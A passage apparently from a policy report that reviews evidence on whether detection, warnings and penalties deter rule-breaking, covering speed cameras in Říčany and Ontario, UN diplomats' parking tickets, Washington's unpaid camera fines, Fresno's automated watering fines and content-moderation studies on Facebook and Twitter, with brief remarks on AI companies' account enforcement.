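Neither measured difference is statistically distinguishable from zero. In the backlog data, the few tickets sent within four days seemed to work slightly better, but that result weakened under further checks and the randomised test did not confirm it. An early seminar abstract by Dušek and Traxler had reported that tickets arriving within a month were more than twice as effective as later ones. Better data overturned both that result and the experts' guesses.

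Sending tickets after four weeks or more did reduce on-time payment, by 7% to 9%, perhaps because drivers infer from a late letter that the authority is disorganised and won't chase the money. Sending them within a day or two may have raised it by 3% to 6%. Faster tickets also reduce speeding sooner, because drivers usually keep driving at their old speed until the letter arrives.

The longest delays were about 100 days, and every letter gave the exact day and place of the offence. The finding may not hold for penalties that arrive years later or that don't make clear what they are for.

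### Notice and fine in the same envelope

The Říčany study mainly compares drivers who got neither notice nor a fine with drivers who got both. It had no group of drivers who were told they had been recorded but were not fined, so it doesn't show that notice alone would work.

Two results suggest that drivers responded more to learning they had been recorded than to the fine. Doubling the fine added little, and cars whose owners didn't pay slowed down too. But the non-payers' speeding rate fell by only 3 to 5 points in the first three weeks, compared with 8 to 11 for those who paid, and people who ignore fines probably differ from other drivers in many ways. Non-payers also still faced a sanction, because the town pursued them for as much as 5,000 crowns (about $220). Drivers learned from every letter that the cameras worked and that speeding would cost them money. A letter without a fine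 would still show that the cameras worked, but it would weaken drivers' belief that they would have to pay for speeding.

British police send many warning letters that carry no penalty, but Savigar-Shaw and Wells, in *Enveloping the research evidence*, report mixed results and little formal evaluation. An early study they cite linked such letters to fewer later crashes but not to fewer convictions. The best result came from a campaign that sent over 700,000 letters to owners of apparently uninsured vehicles, almost 80% of whom reportedly then bought insurance. Some of those owners had presumably just forgotten to renew and needed only a reminder, so letters may work less well against speeding, which is rarely due to forgetting.

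In England and Wales, drivers caught slightly over the limit can take a speed awareness course instead of paying a fine and getting points on their licence. ETSC's *Speed awareness courses more effective than fines* (2018) reports that the course reduced reoffending by up to 23% over six months, more than the ordinary penalty did. But the course takes up drivers' time, and those who don't take it face a fine and points, so it is very different from a warning that the recipient can throw away.

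## Ontario and the United Nations diplomats: violations recorded without a penalty

The Říčany drivers who escaped a ticket did not know that a camera had recorded them, but drivers in the Canadian province of Ontario have known since November 2025 that a speed camera can't lead to a fine, because the province publicly banned such fines. Some Ontario cameras kept recording after the ban. Until 2002, United Nations diplomats in New York could similarly collect hundreds of parking tickets and ignore them all.

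### Ontario's ban

Premier Doug Ford's government allowed municipalities to use speed cameras in 2019. By 2025 more than 40 municipalities had installed over 700 of them, and that September Ford announced he would ban them. According to CP24's *Ford government passes bill banning municipal speed cameras in Ontario* (2025), the government introduced its bill on October 20, limited consultation and debate, and won the final vote ten days later by 69 to 41. From November 14, municipalities could no longer issue tickets or penalty orders for speeding that their cameras recorded.

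The government objected partly to the money the cameras raised. Ford called them a "cash grab", and the Government of Ontario's *Replacing speed cameras with traffic-calming measures* cites one Toronto camera that brought in $7 million. It also argues that cameras don't stop speeding when it happens, because the ticket arrives weeks later. The province instead offered municipalities $210 million for speed bumps, roundabouts, raised crosswalks, bigger signs and more policing.

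The complaint about late tickets is only partly right. Drivers in Říčany did not slow down until the letter came, but late letters worked about as well as early ones. The argument also leaves out general deterrence. Speed bumps work even on people who don't care about fines, but Toronto's mayor, Olivia Chow, pointed out that they would delay fire trucks and ambulances on main roads (Wilson, 2026, *Speeding on this Toronto street up more than 500%*).

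### Faster traffic in Toronto

Toronto had 150 cameras, most of them near schools. After the city switched them off, its staff measured traffic speeds for three days at each of 104 former camera sites and compared them with speeds from when the cameras were running. The two sets of measurements came from different equipment, so staff also checked sites where both had operated at once and found a difference of less than 1 km/h.

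The City of Toronto's *Supplemental Report on the Safety Impacts of the Cancellation* (2026) reports that the 85th-percentile speed, the speed that 85% of vehicles do not exceed, rose by an average of 4.8 km/h (3 mph). It rose at 101 of the 104 sites, according to CP24's *Drivers speeding well above posted limit has surged nearly 400 per cent* (2026). The share of vehicles going at least 11 km/h over the limit rose from 2.0% to 8.1%.

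| Speed | Share of vehicles with cameras | Share of vehicles after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | 79.6% | 56.2% |
| 1–10 km/h over | 18.4% | 35.7% |
| 11–15 km/h over | 1.4% | 5.2% |
| 16 km/h or more over | 0.6% | 2.9% |

On streets with a 30 km/h limit, nearly one vehicle in five was now going at least 11 km/h over it. Still, more than half of all vehicles kept to the limit even though no camera could catch them.

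The study had no comparison streets. Staff measured speeds in fall 2025 or spring 2026, so differences in weather and season could account for some of the change. They are unlikely to account for most of it, because speeds rose almost everywhere and by about as much as they had fallen when the cameras were installed. An earlier evaluation by the Hospital for Sick Children and Toronto Metropolitan University, which the City of Toronto summarises, found that cameras had lowered free-flowing traffic speeds by 3 to 7 km/h, depending on the speed limit. Since speeds fell with the cameras in place and rose again without them, the cameras probably caused the reduction.

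But Toronto lost the recording, the notices and the fines on the same day, so its results share the weakness of New York's for judging what a sanction adds.

### Brampton's cameras kept recording

Brampton, a city just outside Toronto, kept its 185 cameras running after the ban to collect data. This makes it a closer test, because only the tickets stopped. In the last week of ticketing, the cameras recorded 31,581 speeding vehicles. From November 16 to 22, the first full week without tickets, they recorded 71,258, according to CP24's *Brampton councillor says speeding has increased since speed camera ticketing stopped* (2025). The daily average per camera rose from about 24 speeding vehicles to about 55.

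Both counts include only vehicles going at least 11 km/h over the limit, the speed at which Brampton used to start issuing tickets, according to insauga's *Speed cameras only issue tickets to drivers going 11 km/h above*. The published figures don't include slower speeding, which may have risen too.

A change of season is very unlikely to double speeding within a week, although bad weather in the first week could have exaggerated the difference. The figures are also raw counts with no record of how many cars passed, and they came from Rowena Santos, a councillor who opposed the ban. The ban covered all of Ontario, so no nearby town still had camera fines to serve as a control.

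Publicity is a more serious problem. Politicians and news outlets had spent two months telling drivers that the fines would end, and some people may have sped up for a few days because they could. But the rise seems to have lasted longer than the news coverage. In June 2026 Brampton's staff still reported "a significant increase" in vehicles more than 11 km/h over the limit, according to The Pointer's *Feeling the need for speed*. They gave no figure, so it is unclear whether speeding was still at double its old level.

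We also don't know what Brampton's drivers believed about the cameras, though many probably assumed the city had turned them off. The results show that a camera can keep recording every speeder without holding speeds down, but they don't show how drivers would behave if they knew the city was keeping a record of them. Later data will be harder to interpret because the city announced in January that it would use the same cameras to help police track fleeing vehicles and to ticket other offences, as insauga's *Speed cameras will be redeployed to catch different lawbreakers in Brampton* (2026) reports.

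Speeding at 11 km/h or more over the limit roughly quadrupled in Toronto and slightly more than doubled in Brampton. These figures are not comparable enough to show that the cameras still standing in Brampton restrained some drivers, because Toronto's is a share of traffic measured over several months and Brampton's is a count from one week.

### Twenty-five fatal collisions

Toronto had 25 fatal collisions between December 2025 and May 2026, its first winter and spring without speed cameras. In the same months of the four previous years, it had 25, 16, 21 and 17. The count without cameras equalled the highest of the four counts with them.

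News coverage made the increase look clearer than it was. CP24's June article compared the 25 fatal *collisions* with 20, 21 and 16 *deaths* in earlier years, although a single collision can kill several people. It also left out the winter of 2021–22, when 25 collisions killed 27 people while the cameras were on.

Numbers this small vary a lot by chance. If Toronto's true average is 20 fatal collisions in these six months, random variation alone would produce 25 or more in about one year out of six. Only two of the 25 happened within 100 metres of a former camera site. If average speeds at those sites had risen by 10%, the fourth-power rule would predict 46% more fatal crashes there, which would account for less than one of the two. The ban could have had a substantial effect on risk near the old cameras without visibly changing the city's total.

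For the same reason, the figures don't show that the ban was harmless. City staff say they need to look at a longer period. They also plan to study serious injuries, which are more common than deaths, but complete injury records take about six months to arrive.

A later count by Safe Parkside, a residents' group that supports cameras, has similar problems. Torontovka's *«Суровая реальность»* (2026), a Russian-language news report, cites the group's count of 42 road deaths by mid-November 2026, compared with 39 fatal collisions in all of 2025. The 2025 figure was the lowest in a decade, so some increase would be expected anyway from regression to the mean. New York's crash study is much better evidence about harm.

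### Signs and warnings without fines

Parkside Drive, the Toronto street where the group is based, also has a "Watch Your Speed" sign that shows each approaching driver their speed. It gives the immediate feedback that Ontario's government found lacking in camera tickets, but no penalty follows. The sign stood a few metres from the old speed camera and kept counting after the ban. It recorded 556 vehicles travelling at 60 km/h or more, at least 20 km/h over the limit, in July 2025 and 3,675 in July 2026.

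Comparing the same month in both years removes most of the seasonal effect. The sign may well have slowed some drivers in both summers, though the comparison can't show how many. It shows that on this street the sign was a poor substitute for the fine. But Parkside is only one street, and campaigners publicised it because speeding there was bad. The camera's record was also patchy, since vandals had reportedly cut it down four times by April 2025.

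Reports from cities that send warnings before they start fining are more encouraging. San Francisco began sending speed camera warnings in March 2025 and fines on August 5. The day before the fines began, the City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie Takes Major Step to Improve Public Safety* announced that drivers were already slowing down. This is closer to a test of warnings alone than anything in the Říčany study.

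ABC7 News' *Here's how many speeding drivers SF's new traffic cameras caught in May* reports that the cameras produced nearly 100,000 warnings that month, so many drivers evidently did not slow down enough. SFMTA's *One Year in, Speeding is Down by 79% at Speed Safety Camera* reports that the number of vehicles speeding at camera sites had fallen by 79% by the programme's first anniversary, when fines had been in force for months. Some of that fall came during the warning period, so the figure does not measure what the fines added.

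Oakland, across the bay, sent warnings for two months before its first tickets in March 2026. On one road, the 85th-percentile speed dropped from 57 mph in 2024 to 47 mph in 2026, according to the City of Oakland's *Oakland speed cameras significantly slow drivers down, report finds*. That drop was the largest in the city, and it again combines the effects of warnings and fines. Toronto sent more than 25,000 warning letters in early 2020, but the pandemic cut traffic before the warning period ended, which would have made any effect hard to measure.

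Even if drivers clearly slowed down during a warning period, that would not prove that people respond to warnings without a sanction. A driver who got a San Francisco warning in June knew that the same speed would bring a fine of at least $50 in August. The warning made that future fine more believable, so the driver may have slowed down early to get into the habit. An AI company's warning could work the same way, but only if users believe the company will eventually ban them.

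### Diplomats who could ignore their tickets

Diplomats at the United Nations faced no such deadline. New York City ticketed their illegally parked cars like anyone else's. It could detect violations, attribute them and notify the diplomats, but diplomatic immunity prevented it from punishing them for refusing to pay. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, worth over $18 million.

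Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, used the city's records to compare diplomats from 149 countries. Nearly all worked in the same part of Manhattan and faced no penalties, so differences between them should mostly reflect the habits and standards they brought with them.

Those differences were enormous:

| Country | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, before November 2002 | After November 2002 |
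|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Bulgaria | 119.0 | 1.64 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| France | 6.2 | 0.14 |
| Germany | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Norway | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Kuwait's nine diplomats each left a ticket unpaid on about two days out of three. Diplomats from 22 countries, including Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, had essentially no unpaid tickets. Their compliance is hard to reconcile with Becker's theory of deterrence, which predicts that almost everyone will break a rule if doing so is convenient and carries no penalty.

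Fisman and Miguel argue that diplomats followed their home countries' norms about corruption. They compared unpaid tickets with an index of perceived corruption and estimated that moving from Nigeria's score to Norway's was associated with about 80% fewer violations. The pattern held when they controlled for national income, and also when they counted only tickets issued late at night and well away from the UN, which diplomats were less likely to have received while working.

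Corruption explains only part of the variation in unpaid tickets. Kuwait had the worst parking record but a fairly good corruption score, while Colombia and Ecuador had poor scores and no unpaid tickets. The raw correlation between the corruption ranking and unpaid tickets per diplomat was only about 0.18. An unpaid ticket also results from two decisions, whether to park illegally and whether to pay afterwards. Turkish diplomats, for example, parked illegally quite often but paid their fines.

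Some diplomats may have obeyed the parking rules because they feared trouble at home rather than because they thought the rules were right. Fisman and Miguel looked for signs of this and found few. A search of 504 European news outlets found only 25 stories on the subject, most of them about the general problem rather than a particular country's offenders. Diplomats with many early tickets did not leave New York sooner, and a former city official said that missions rarely, if ever, punished their staff for parking violations. This evidence does not rule out quieter pressure from colleagues or superiors.

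Informal pressure can matter. *Cultures of Corruption* (Fisman and Miguel, 2006), an earlier version of the research, reported that violations temporarily fell by about 80% after the attacks of September 11, 2001, although the diplomats' immunity had not changed. The fall was steeper among diplomats from countries with larger Muslim populations. Fisman and Miguel speculate that diplomats may have feared police harassment or bad publicity.

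Diplomats also broke the parking rules more often the longer they stayed in New York. The proportional increase was largest among those from the least corrupt countries, though they started from a very low level. The published article reports an average increase of 8.4% for each extra month, but its table uses the logarithm of months, which would imply a much smaller increase of about 6% each time a diplomat's stay doubled. Under either reading, violations rose over time, similar to what happened in Říčany, where drivers who went unpunished gradually drove faster.

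### When the city could take their plates

In October 2002 the US State Department allowed New York to take the diplomatic licence plates off cars with three or more unpaid tickets. The city had already punished 30 countries as a warning to others. A new law also let the city ask for the debts, plus 10%, to be deducted from American aid to the offending countries, but nobody used that power.

After the change, unpaid violations fell by over 98%, from an average of about 196 per country per year to about 4. Diplomats paying more of their tickets explains little of the drop, because violations still fell by well over 90% when Fisman and Miguel counted paid tickets as well.

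There was no control group either, because the new rule applied to every country at once. But the fall was so large and sudden that it is hard to think of another cause. It also lasted at least three years, unlike the drop after September 11.

Norms had restrained some diplomats without any penalty, and the threat of a penalty restrained nearly all of the rest. Norms still had some effect alongside that threat. After 2002, diplomats from more corrupt countries continued to have more unpaid tickets than others, but all had so few that the difference hardly mattered in practice. Ontario's results look similar in one respect, since most Toronto drivers kept to the limit after the ban, and the fines had mainly restrained a large minority.

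The study gives less evidence about how severe a penalty needs to be. The consequence of ignoring tickets went from nothing to losing the plates, which is much worse than a typical $55 fine. A fine that diplomats had to pay might have worked as well, or nearly as well, but New York never tried it.

### Uncollected fines in Washington, D.C.

Washington fines everyone its traffic cameras catch, but it has had little power to collect from residents of neighbouring Maryland and Virginia. It can't suspend another state's driving licence, and it can clamp or tow a car only if it finds it on a public street in the city. In 2023 it had just four crews fitting clamps. Axios' *Unpaid traffic tickets in D.C. stack up to nearly $1.3 billion* (2023) reported that drivers by then owed the city nearly $1.3 billion in traffic and parking fines going back to 2000. Speeding and red-light cameras accounted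 for $840.8 million of that.

For an out-of-state driver who avoids the clamping crews, such a ticket is much like a diplomat's before 2002, except that the debt remains and the city may one day find a way to collect it. Since October 2024, a local law called the STEER Act has allowed the city's attorney general to sue dangerous drivers from other states. The office has filed 29 lawsuits and won 10 judgments under the law, according to The Banner.

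In March 2026, the D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Secures $531,192 from Dangerous Maryland and Virginia Drivers* announced that nine judgments and five settlements required 14 drivers to pay a total of $531,192. This is less than 0.1% of what camera offenders owed in 2023, and a court order does not mean the money has been paid. The office also sued five more Maryland drivers, one of whom owed $284,000 for 910 violations.

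Lawsuits make sense for drivers like these, who owe enough to justify a lawyer's time and may be unusually dangerous. Carscoops, citing the Washington Post, reports that the most extreme speeders commit less than 1% of the city's recorded violations but account for about 30% of its fatal crashes since 2019. But a driver with three unpaid tickets has almost no chance of being sued. Even in the worst cases, it can be hard to attribute violations to a particular driver. One man from Maryland got 826 speeding tickets in about four years on cars with 15 different licence plates.

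Such drivers are not evidence that unpaid fines cause extreme speeding. Some of New York's worst speeders pay their fines and keep speeding, and anyone with 900 tickets is by definition someone tickets don't deter. A fairer test would be whether Maryland and Virginia drivers reoffended more after a first ticket than Washington residents who passed the same cameras equally often.

Maryland has the same problem with visiting drivers. Hundreds of thousands of drivers have ignored tickets from cameras in its highway work zones, according to WTOP's *Out-of-state speed camera violators might have to pay up under new bill* (2026). In January, Maryland's governor backed a bill that would let the state make agreements with other states to enforce each other's camera fines. Such agreements could help collect fines from ordinary offenders, who aren't worth suing individually.

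## Fresno: automatic fines for watering, and why the city stopped them

Washington has trouble collecting its camera fines, but Fresno, California, could add a fine to the offender's next water bill. Since the mid-1990s, the city has limited summer lawn watering to three nights a week. By 2013 it had installed smart meters, which report water use every fifteen minutes, at all 114,508 of its single-family homes. *Man vs. Machine* (Browne, Gazze and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial from summer 2018 in which the city used those meters to fine illegal watering automatically. Violations fell by 17%. A month after the trial ended, the city council suspended the fines.

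Until then Fresno had relied on five part-time inspectors, who issued 3,113 fines in 2016. That summer 68% of households broke the watering rules at least once, but the city sanctioned only 0.4% of violations. A lack of data was not the main problem. According to a staff report to the council, *Actions related to a Pilot Program for Automated Enforcement* (Burns, 2018), the city already used meter readings to choose which homes to inspect, but it sent a notice only if an inspector then saw the violation in person.

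A meter doesn't show whether water went to a sprinkler or a shower, so the council had adopted a rule of thumb in October 2017. A home that used more than 300 gallons (about 1,100 litres) in an hour when watering was banned counted as breaking the rules. A burst pipe or filling a pool could trigger a false positive.

### Twelve groups

The researchers randomly assigned households to twelve groups and analysed 88,904 of them. Inspectors continued to enforce the rules for about 55% of households, and the other 45% moved to automatic enforcement, with a threshold of 300, 500 or 700 gallons an hour. Under both systems, the researchers also assigned households to full, half or quarter fines.

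In June the city mailed every household an explanation of its enforcement method and fines. It sent a letter within days of a violation, and under automatic enforcement the letter gave the time and the amount of water used. Households got only a warning for their first month with a violation. Full fines were $50 for the second month with a violation, $100 for the third and $200 for each one after that. The average monthly water bill was about $79. The city punished at most one violation a month, so no household could get more than a warning and two fines for the three-month trial.

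| Outcome | Inspectors, full fines | Automatic enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Households warned during the trial | 2% | 36% |
| Households fined during the trial | 0.1% | 14% |
| Hours in violation per household per month | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Households with a violation in a given month | 51% | 47% |

Water use fell by 2.9%, or 17 gallons per household per day, according to *A Three-Month Randomized Controlled Trial of Automated Enforcement*, a review by the trial's funder, Arnold Ventures. The effect grew from 1.5% in July to about 4% in September. During hours when watering was banned, use fell by about 8% in August and September, while use in permitted hours barely changed, so households do not seem to have moved their watering to legal times.

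Larger fines added little. Among households with the 300-gallon threshold, violations fell by 25% with full fines and 26% with quarter fines. In the 500-gallon groups, they fell by 23% with full fines and 12% with quarter fines, but the researchers found no consistent effect of fine size across the whole trial. This was a weak test of severity, because the first letter never carried a fine and most households never got a second. The trial also compared large fines only with small ones, not with no fines.

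### Why catching everyone changed so little

The 17% figure counts every banned hour with use above 300 gallons, but two-thirds of the households under automatic enforcement were penalized only above 500 or 700 gallons. These households faced no consequences for violations between 300 and 499 gallons, which made up 64% of violations among households still under the inspectors.

The results by threshold, averaged over the three fine levels, show how much this mattered:

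| Threshold (gallons an hour) | Households warned | Households fined | Fall in violations | Fall in water use | Extra households complaining each month, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 58% | 27% | 25% | 5% | 150 |
| 500 | 34% | 11% | 17% | 2% | 65 |
| 700 | 17% | 4% | 9% | 1% | 22 |

Even at 300 gallons, three-quarters of the violations remained, partly because a household could be penalized only once a month. Under the inspectors, a household that broke the rules in a given month did so for about seven hours on average. Under automatic enforcement, the first of those hours would bring a letter, but the household could then leave its sprinkler settings unchanged until the end of the month without further penalty, even though detection was close to perfect.

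The trial was also short. The first letters went out on July 18, and the city paused penalties from August 1 to 12 to catch up on phone calls. Many lawns run on sprinkler timers, which people set in spring and forget. Browne and colleagues expect a permanent programme would have had a larger effect.

Under automatic enforcement, 63.5% of households got no letter, 22% got only a warning, 9% got a warning and one fine, and 6% got a warning and two fines. The households with no letter used roughly 15% less water than the average household did when inspectors enforced the rules. The researchers suggest that most of the saving came from this group, which would make it mostly an effect of general deterrence.

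That inference is shaky, as they partly acknowledge. Heavy users get the letters, so households that got none would have used less than average even if the policy had done nothing. Households also used less after each letter, but letters tend to follow unusually heavy weeks, so some of that fall is regression to the mean.

Comparing the randomised groups is more reliable. Automatic enforcement raised the share of households that never broke the 300-gallon rule only from 33% to 34%, but cut the share that broke it in all three months from about 34% to 27%. Most of the change came from households that broke the rule at least once but not every month. This looks more like people learning from a letter, as drivers did in Říčany, than people obeying because of the June announcement. It isn't conclusive, because households had half of July to break the rule before any letters went out.

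### Complaints and the end of the fines

Browne and colleagues report that automatic enforcement increased complaints by 1,102%. Their results table implies a smaller rise of about 640%, from 0.12% of households a month to 0.92%. Although fewer than one household in a hundred complained in a given month, the complaints overwhelmed the utility's phone line.

The utility logged 1,370 complaints and disputes during the trial. About a quarter were general complaints about a notice, and another 22% asked the city to review a notice or a reading. Pools, ponds and spas accounted for 13%. Only 14 callers said specifically that they had followed the schedule. Others blamed a gardener or said someone was stealing their water, and a meter can't show who used the water. Wealthier households and heavy water users complained the most, though wealthier households cut their use by about the same percentage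 as everyone else. Some council members talked about "Big Brother".

In October 2018, after the trial ended, the city moved everyone else to automatic enforcement, presumably at the legal threshold of 300 gallons. So many customers called that the conservation programme suspended all field services and brought its field staff indoors to answer phones, but many callers still couldn't get through (Burns, 2019, *Actions related to updating water conservation measures*).

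On November 1 the council halted fines based on meter data and cancelled those issued since October 1 (The Business Journal, 2018). Garry Bredefeld, a councilman who co-sponsored the measure, said that constituents who asked city hall to explain their violations were not getting a timely response, "if they get a response at all".

The following April the council weakened the rules. It raised the threshold to 400 gallons, forgave one incident a month, halved the fines and allowed more hours of watering. Fines based on meter data were due to return in May 2020, after a year in which the city sent only notices, but KFSN's *Fresno's watering rules are changing* (2019) reported that the council wanted another review first. When the pandemic began, staff decided it was a bad time to ask the council about the fines.

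They finally asked in October 2024, but the council tabled the request, as Burns (2024) records in *Actions related to updating water conservation measures*. The council tabled a second request from Burns that December. According to the City of Fresno's *2025 Water Shortage Contingency Plan* (2026), the city still cannot impose fines based on meter data alone.

### Rules written for rare enforcement

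The backlash may have happened because nobody had written the watering rules with full enforcement in mind. Van Doren, in *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, compares them to the 55 mph limit on a Maryland highway where almost everyone drives faster. He calls strict laws with little enforcement "optimal hypocrisy" because activists get the law they want, while the more numerous moderate voters can ignore it.

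Automatic enforcement upsets that arrangement without changing the text of the rule. A $50 fine imposed for 0.4% of violations costs an average of 20 cents per violation. If it is imposed for every violation, it costs $50, 250 times as much. Fresno's monthly limit and free first warning made the increase considerably smaller. But the council had also raised the fines in 2017, even though a far higher chance of punishment was a reason to lower them.

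The rule also covered ordinary behaviour. At the legal threshold, 58% of households got at least a warning within three months. Operators of speed cameras usually avoid this by ignoring minor speeding.

The trial offers some evidence that Fresno could have kept the programme with better rules. With a 500-gallon threshold, the city would have kept about two-thirds of the fall in violations and had less than half the extra complaints. Halving the fines at the 300-gallon threshold cut extra complaints from 187 to 131 per 10,000 households a month, and violations fell by almost as much as with full fines. The city already had this data when it put every household under automatic enforcement, but staff had not finished using the results to rewrite the rules.

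The case for warnings is weaker. Every household had received a mailing before the trial, and the first violation carried no fine, yet people still called. Households warned automatically were nearly 6 percentage points more likely to call than those warned by an inspector. Perhaps they trusted the meter less, or perhaps inspectors mostly caught violations that were hard to deny.

Even with better rules, the city could not have handled the phone calls. Its planning document had treated 5,000 notices in the first month as an unlikely upper bound, compared with about 1,000 a month before. Over the three months, more than 14,000 households under automatic enforcement got at least one notice. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, a theoretical paper about regulators and firms, describes a similar problem. If people must review the violations that AI flags and there are too few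 reviewers, more monitoring can create a backlog instead of deterrence. AI companies that ban accounts automatically face a version of this problem when users appeal.

The improved rules were never properly tested, because the council never allowed meter-based fines under them. Its refusals in 2024 don't settle whether the rules would have worked, since staff had by then added new fines of up to $500 for severe droughts. With a higher threshold, lower fines and a gradual rollout, the programme would probably have been much easier to defend but saved less water. Those changes would not have guaranteed its survival, as Ontario banned speed camera fines even though Brampton's cameras had a tolerance too.

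### Letters without fines

The trial doesn't isolate the effect of detection, since meters recorded violations in every group. Automatic enforcement added a letter, the threat of a fine and sometimes the fine itself, and no group received letters without that threat. But recording violations was not enough on its own, because households subject to enforcement by inspectors kept breaking the rules.

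Some results suggest that the letters did more to reduce water use than the payments did. Water use dropped soon after letters about second and third violations went out, before the fines appeared on a bill. But those letters warned people that a fine was coming. Browne and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by West and colleagues, in which another city told heavy users that they would have broken a planned rule and what the fines would be. The city never put the rule into force, but those households cut their water use by 31%. Some of that drop may again be regression to the mean, because the city chose the households based on a single week of heavy use. They also had good reason to expect the fines.

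Fresno has since become a longer test of sending notices without fines. Its meters still flag excessive use and the city still notifies households, but they have had years to learn that a meter reading alone won't lead to a fine. In 2024 Burns told the council that the city had "no effective mechanism" to enforce the rules without automatic fines. The report gave no figures, and the department was asking for its power to fine back. The city's 2026 plan is more positive, citing lower water use per person as a sign that its conservation measures work. But those measures include rebates for replacing lawns and installing efficient appliances, so the decline is weak evidence of what the notices achieve.

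## Online platforms: warnings, removals and later behaviour

Social media companies and AI companies need software that judges what people write or search for, whereas Fresno's meters measured gallons. They usually penalise people by removing a comment or an account rather than by fining them. Researchers have studied how people behave after such penalties, and after warnings alone. In the largest study, when Facebook deleted a comment and warned its author, the author's violations fell by about half in the following week. Hiding a comment without a warning had no measurable effect on its author.

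### Hidden and deleted comments on Facebook

Facebook's software gives each comment a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to break the rule against violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hides the comment, and readers see it only if they switch from the default view to one that shows all comments. Above a higher threshold, Facebook deletes the comment and sends the author a warning. Authors with one other recent violation also cannot post for a day.

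*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) compared users whose comments scored just above a threshold with users whose comments scored just below it, as the Říčany researchers did with speeds. A randomised trial would have meant deliberately leaving some threats online. The study used 412 million comments that 1.3 million American adults posted in the summer of 2022. Cheng worked for Meta, which owns Facebook.

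For each user, they took the first comment that scored close to a threshold. They then counted how many of the user's later comments Facebook hid or deleted. These are the results for users with no recent violation:

| Days after the comment | Later violations per user, after deletion | Later comments and posts per user, after deletion | Later violations per user, after hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
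| 7 | −0.117 | −4.6 | +0.007 |
| 14 | −0.144 | −5.7 | +0.005 |
| 21 | −0.196 | −4.0 (not significant) | +0.018 |
| 28 | −0.192 | −2.0 (not significant) | +0.032 |

None of the results for hiding is statistically distinguishable from zero. Deletion cut violations in the first week by about half and commenting by about a third, compared with averages of 0.23 violations and 13 comments among users just below the deletion threshold. Some of the early fall in violations therefore came from people posting less. Over four weeks, their commenting returned to roughly its usual level, but violations stayed lower.

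Horta Ribeiro and colleagues call the effect on violations long-lasting, but their counts are cumulative. About 60% of the four-week reduction came in the first seven days, and none came in the fourth week. Users did not later make up for the violations they had skipped, but it isn't clear that they were still behaving better after a month. By contrast, ticketed drivers in Říčany were still driving more slowly after two years.

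Repeat offenders, who got a one-day suspension as well as the warning, had 0.11 fewer violations in the first week and 0.28 fewer over four weeks. These reductions were similar to those for first-time offenders. The two groups probably differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether the suspension had any additional effect.

The result for hiding is fairly precise because it comes from more than 700,000 users. As the paper describes it, only deletion comes with a warning, so hiding is a case of detection without notice. Users whose comments were hidden carried on as before, like the speeding drivers in Říčany who never got a letter. Hiding can still reduce harm because fewer people see the comment. The comparison with deletion is imperfect because Facebook hides milder comments than it deletes, and a warning might have had less effect on the users who wrote them too.

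Deletion also changed how other people behaved. Threads with 20 or fewer comments averaged 1.5 later violations when they were just below the threshold, and deletion prevented almost one per thread. The estimate barely changed when the researchers left out the original author. Other users probably behaved better because they never saw the comment that would have provoked them. General deterrence can't explain the effect, because Facebook shows other users no sign that it has deleted anything. Nobody else sees a private conversation with a chatbot, so an AI company can't expect this benefit.

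The study counts only the violations that Facebook caught. A user who learned to misspell a threat so that the software missed it would appear to have reformed. Houston's red-light cameras had a similar problem, because fewer tickets did not clearly mean fewer crashes.

### A stranger's warning on Twitter

The warning on Facebook came with a small loss, but in *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues tested a warning by itself. In July 2020 they identified 5,754 recently created Twitter accounts that had used hateful terms. Twitter suspended 59 of them within two weeks. The researchers then selected 4,327 followers of 27 suspended accounts, choosing only followers who used hateful terms in at least 3% of their own tweets.

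The researchers randomly assigned each follower of a suspended user to receive one of six warnings or none. They tweeted the warnings publicly from accounts they had created, each with about 100 followers. In each warning, they told the recipient that Twitter had suspended someone the recipient followed, and that hateful language could get the recipient suspended too.

Before the warnings, an average of 7% of the followers' tweets contained hateful terms. In the week after a warning, that share fell by 0.7 percentage points, or about 10%. Someone who tweeted eight times a day would have posted roughly 0.4 fewer hateful tweets that week. The effect had disappeared a month later, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021).

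The most effective wording acknowledged the recipient's right to free expression before mentioning suspension, and may have cut hateful language by 15% to 20%. The two messages that stressed what the user would lose did the least, and neither had a statistically significant effect. This fits only loosely with the finding that severity matters less than certainty, because the differences between the messages were small and there were no significant differences in the planned comparisons between stronger and weaker versions of each.

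Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the warnings may have made people think about their language rather than fear a suspension. They point to a test in which Twitter asked people to reconsider an offensive reply before posting it. About a third reviewed the reply or didn't send it. If reflection explains the result, a polite reminder might work as well as a threat, at least for a few days.

A warning from Twitter itself could have had more effect, because Twitter could carry out the threat. It could also have caused a backlash, though the researchers looked for one after their own messages and found none. Their warnings were also public, so some recipients may have been embarrassed in front of their followers, whereas only the user sees a warning from ChatGPT.

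### Warnings to people looking for sexual material

Jeremy Prichard, a professor of criminal law at the University of Tasmania, and his colleagues tested warnings that appear before the offence. They could not legally or ethically offer people child sexual abuse material, so they substituted pornography advertised as "barely legal". They built a working bodybuilding website called GetFit, promoted it to young Australian men on social media and placed fake advertisements on it for a pornography site.

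In *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (2021), Prichard, Wortley and colleagues randomly assigned 419 people who clicked the advertisement to see one of four full-screen warnings or none. The participants did not know they were in an experiment. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention programmes, reports that 73% of those who saw no warning then tried to enter the pornography site, compared with 48% of those who read that viewing the material might lead to arrest. Each of these two groups had about 100 people, so the true difference could plausibly be from 12 to 38 percentage points.

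In a second trial, the advertisement offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan, Krone et al., 2022) found that 60% of men who saw no warning tried to enter the site. A text warning about the law reduced this to 43%. The same text with a nine-second animation, in which a man uploads an image and police arrest him, reduced it to 38%.

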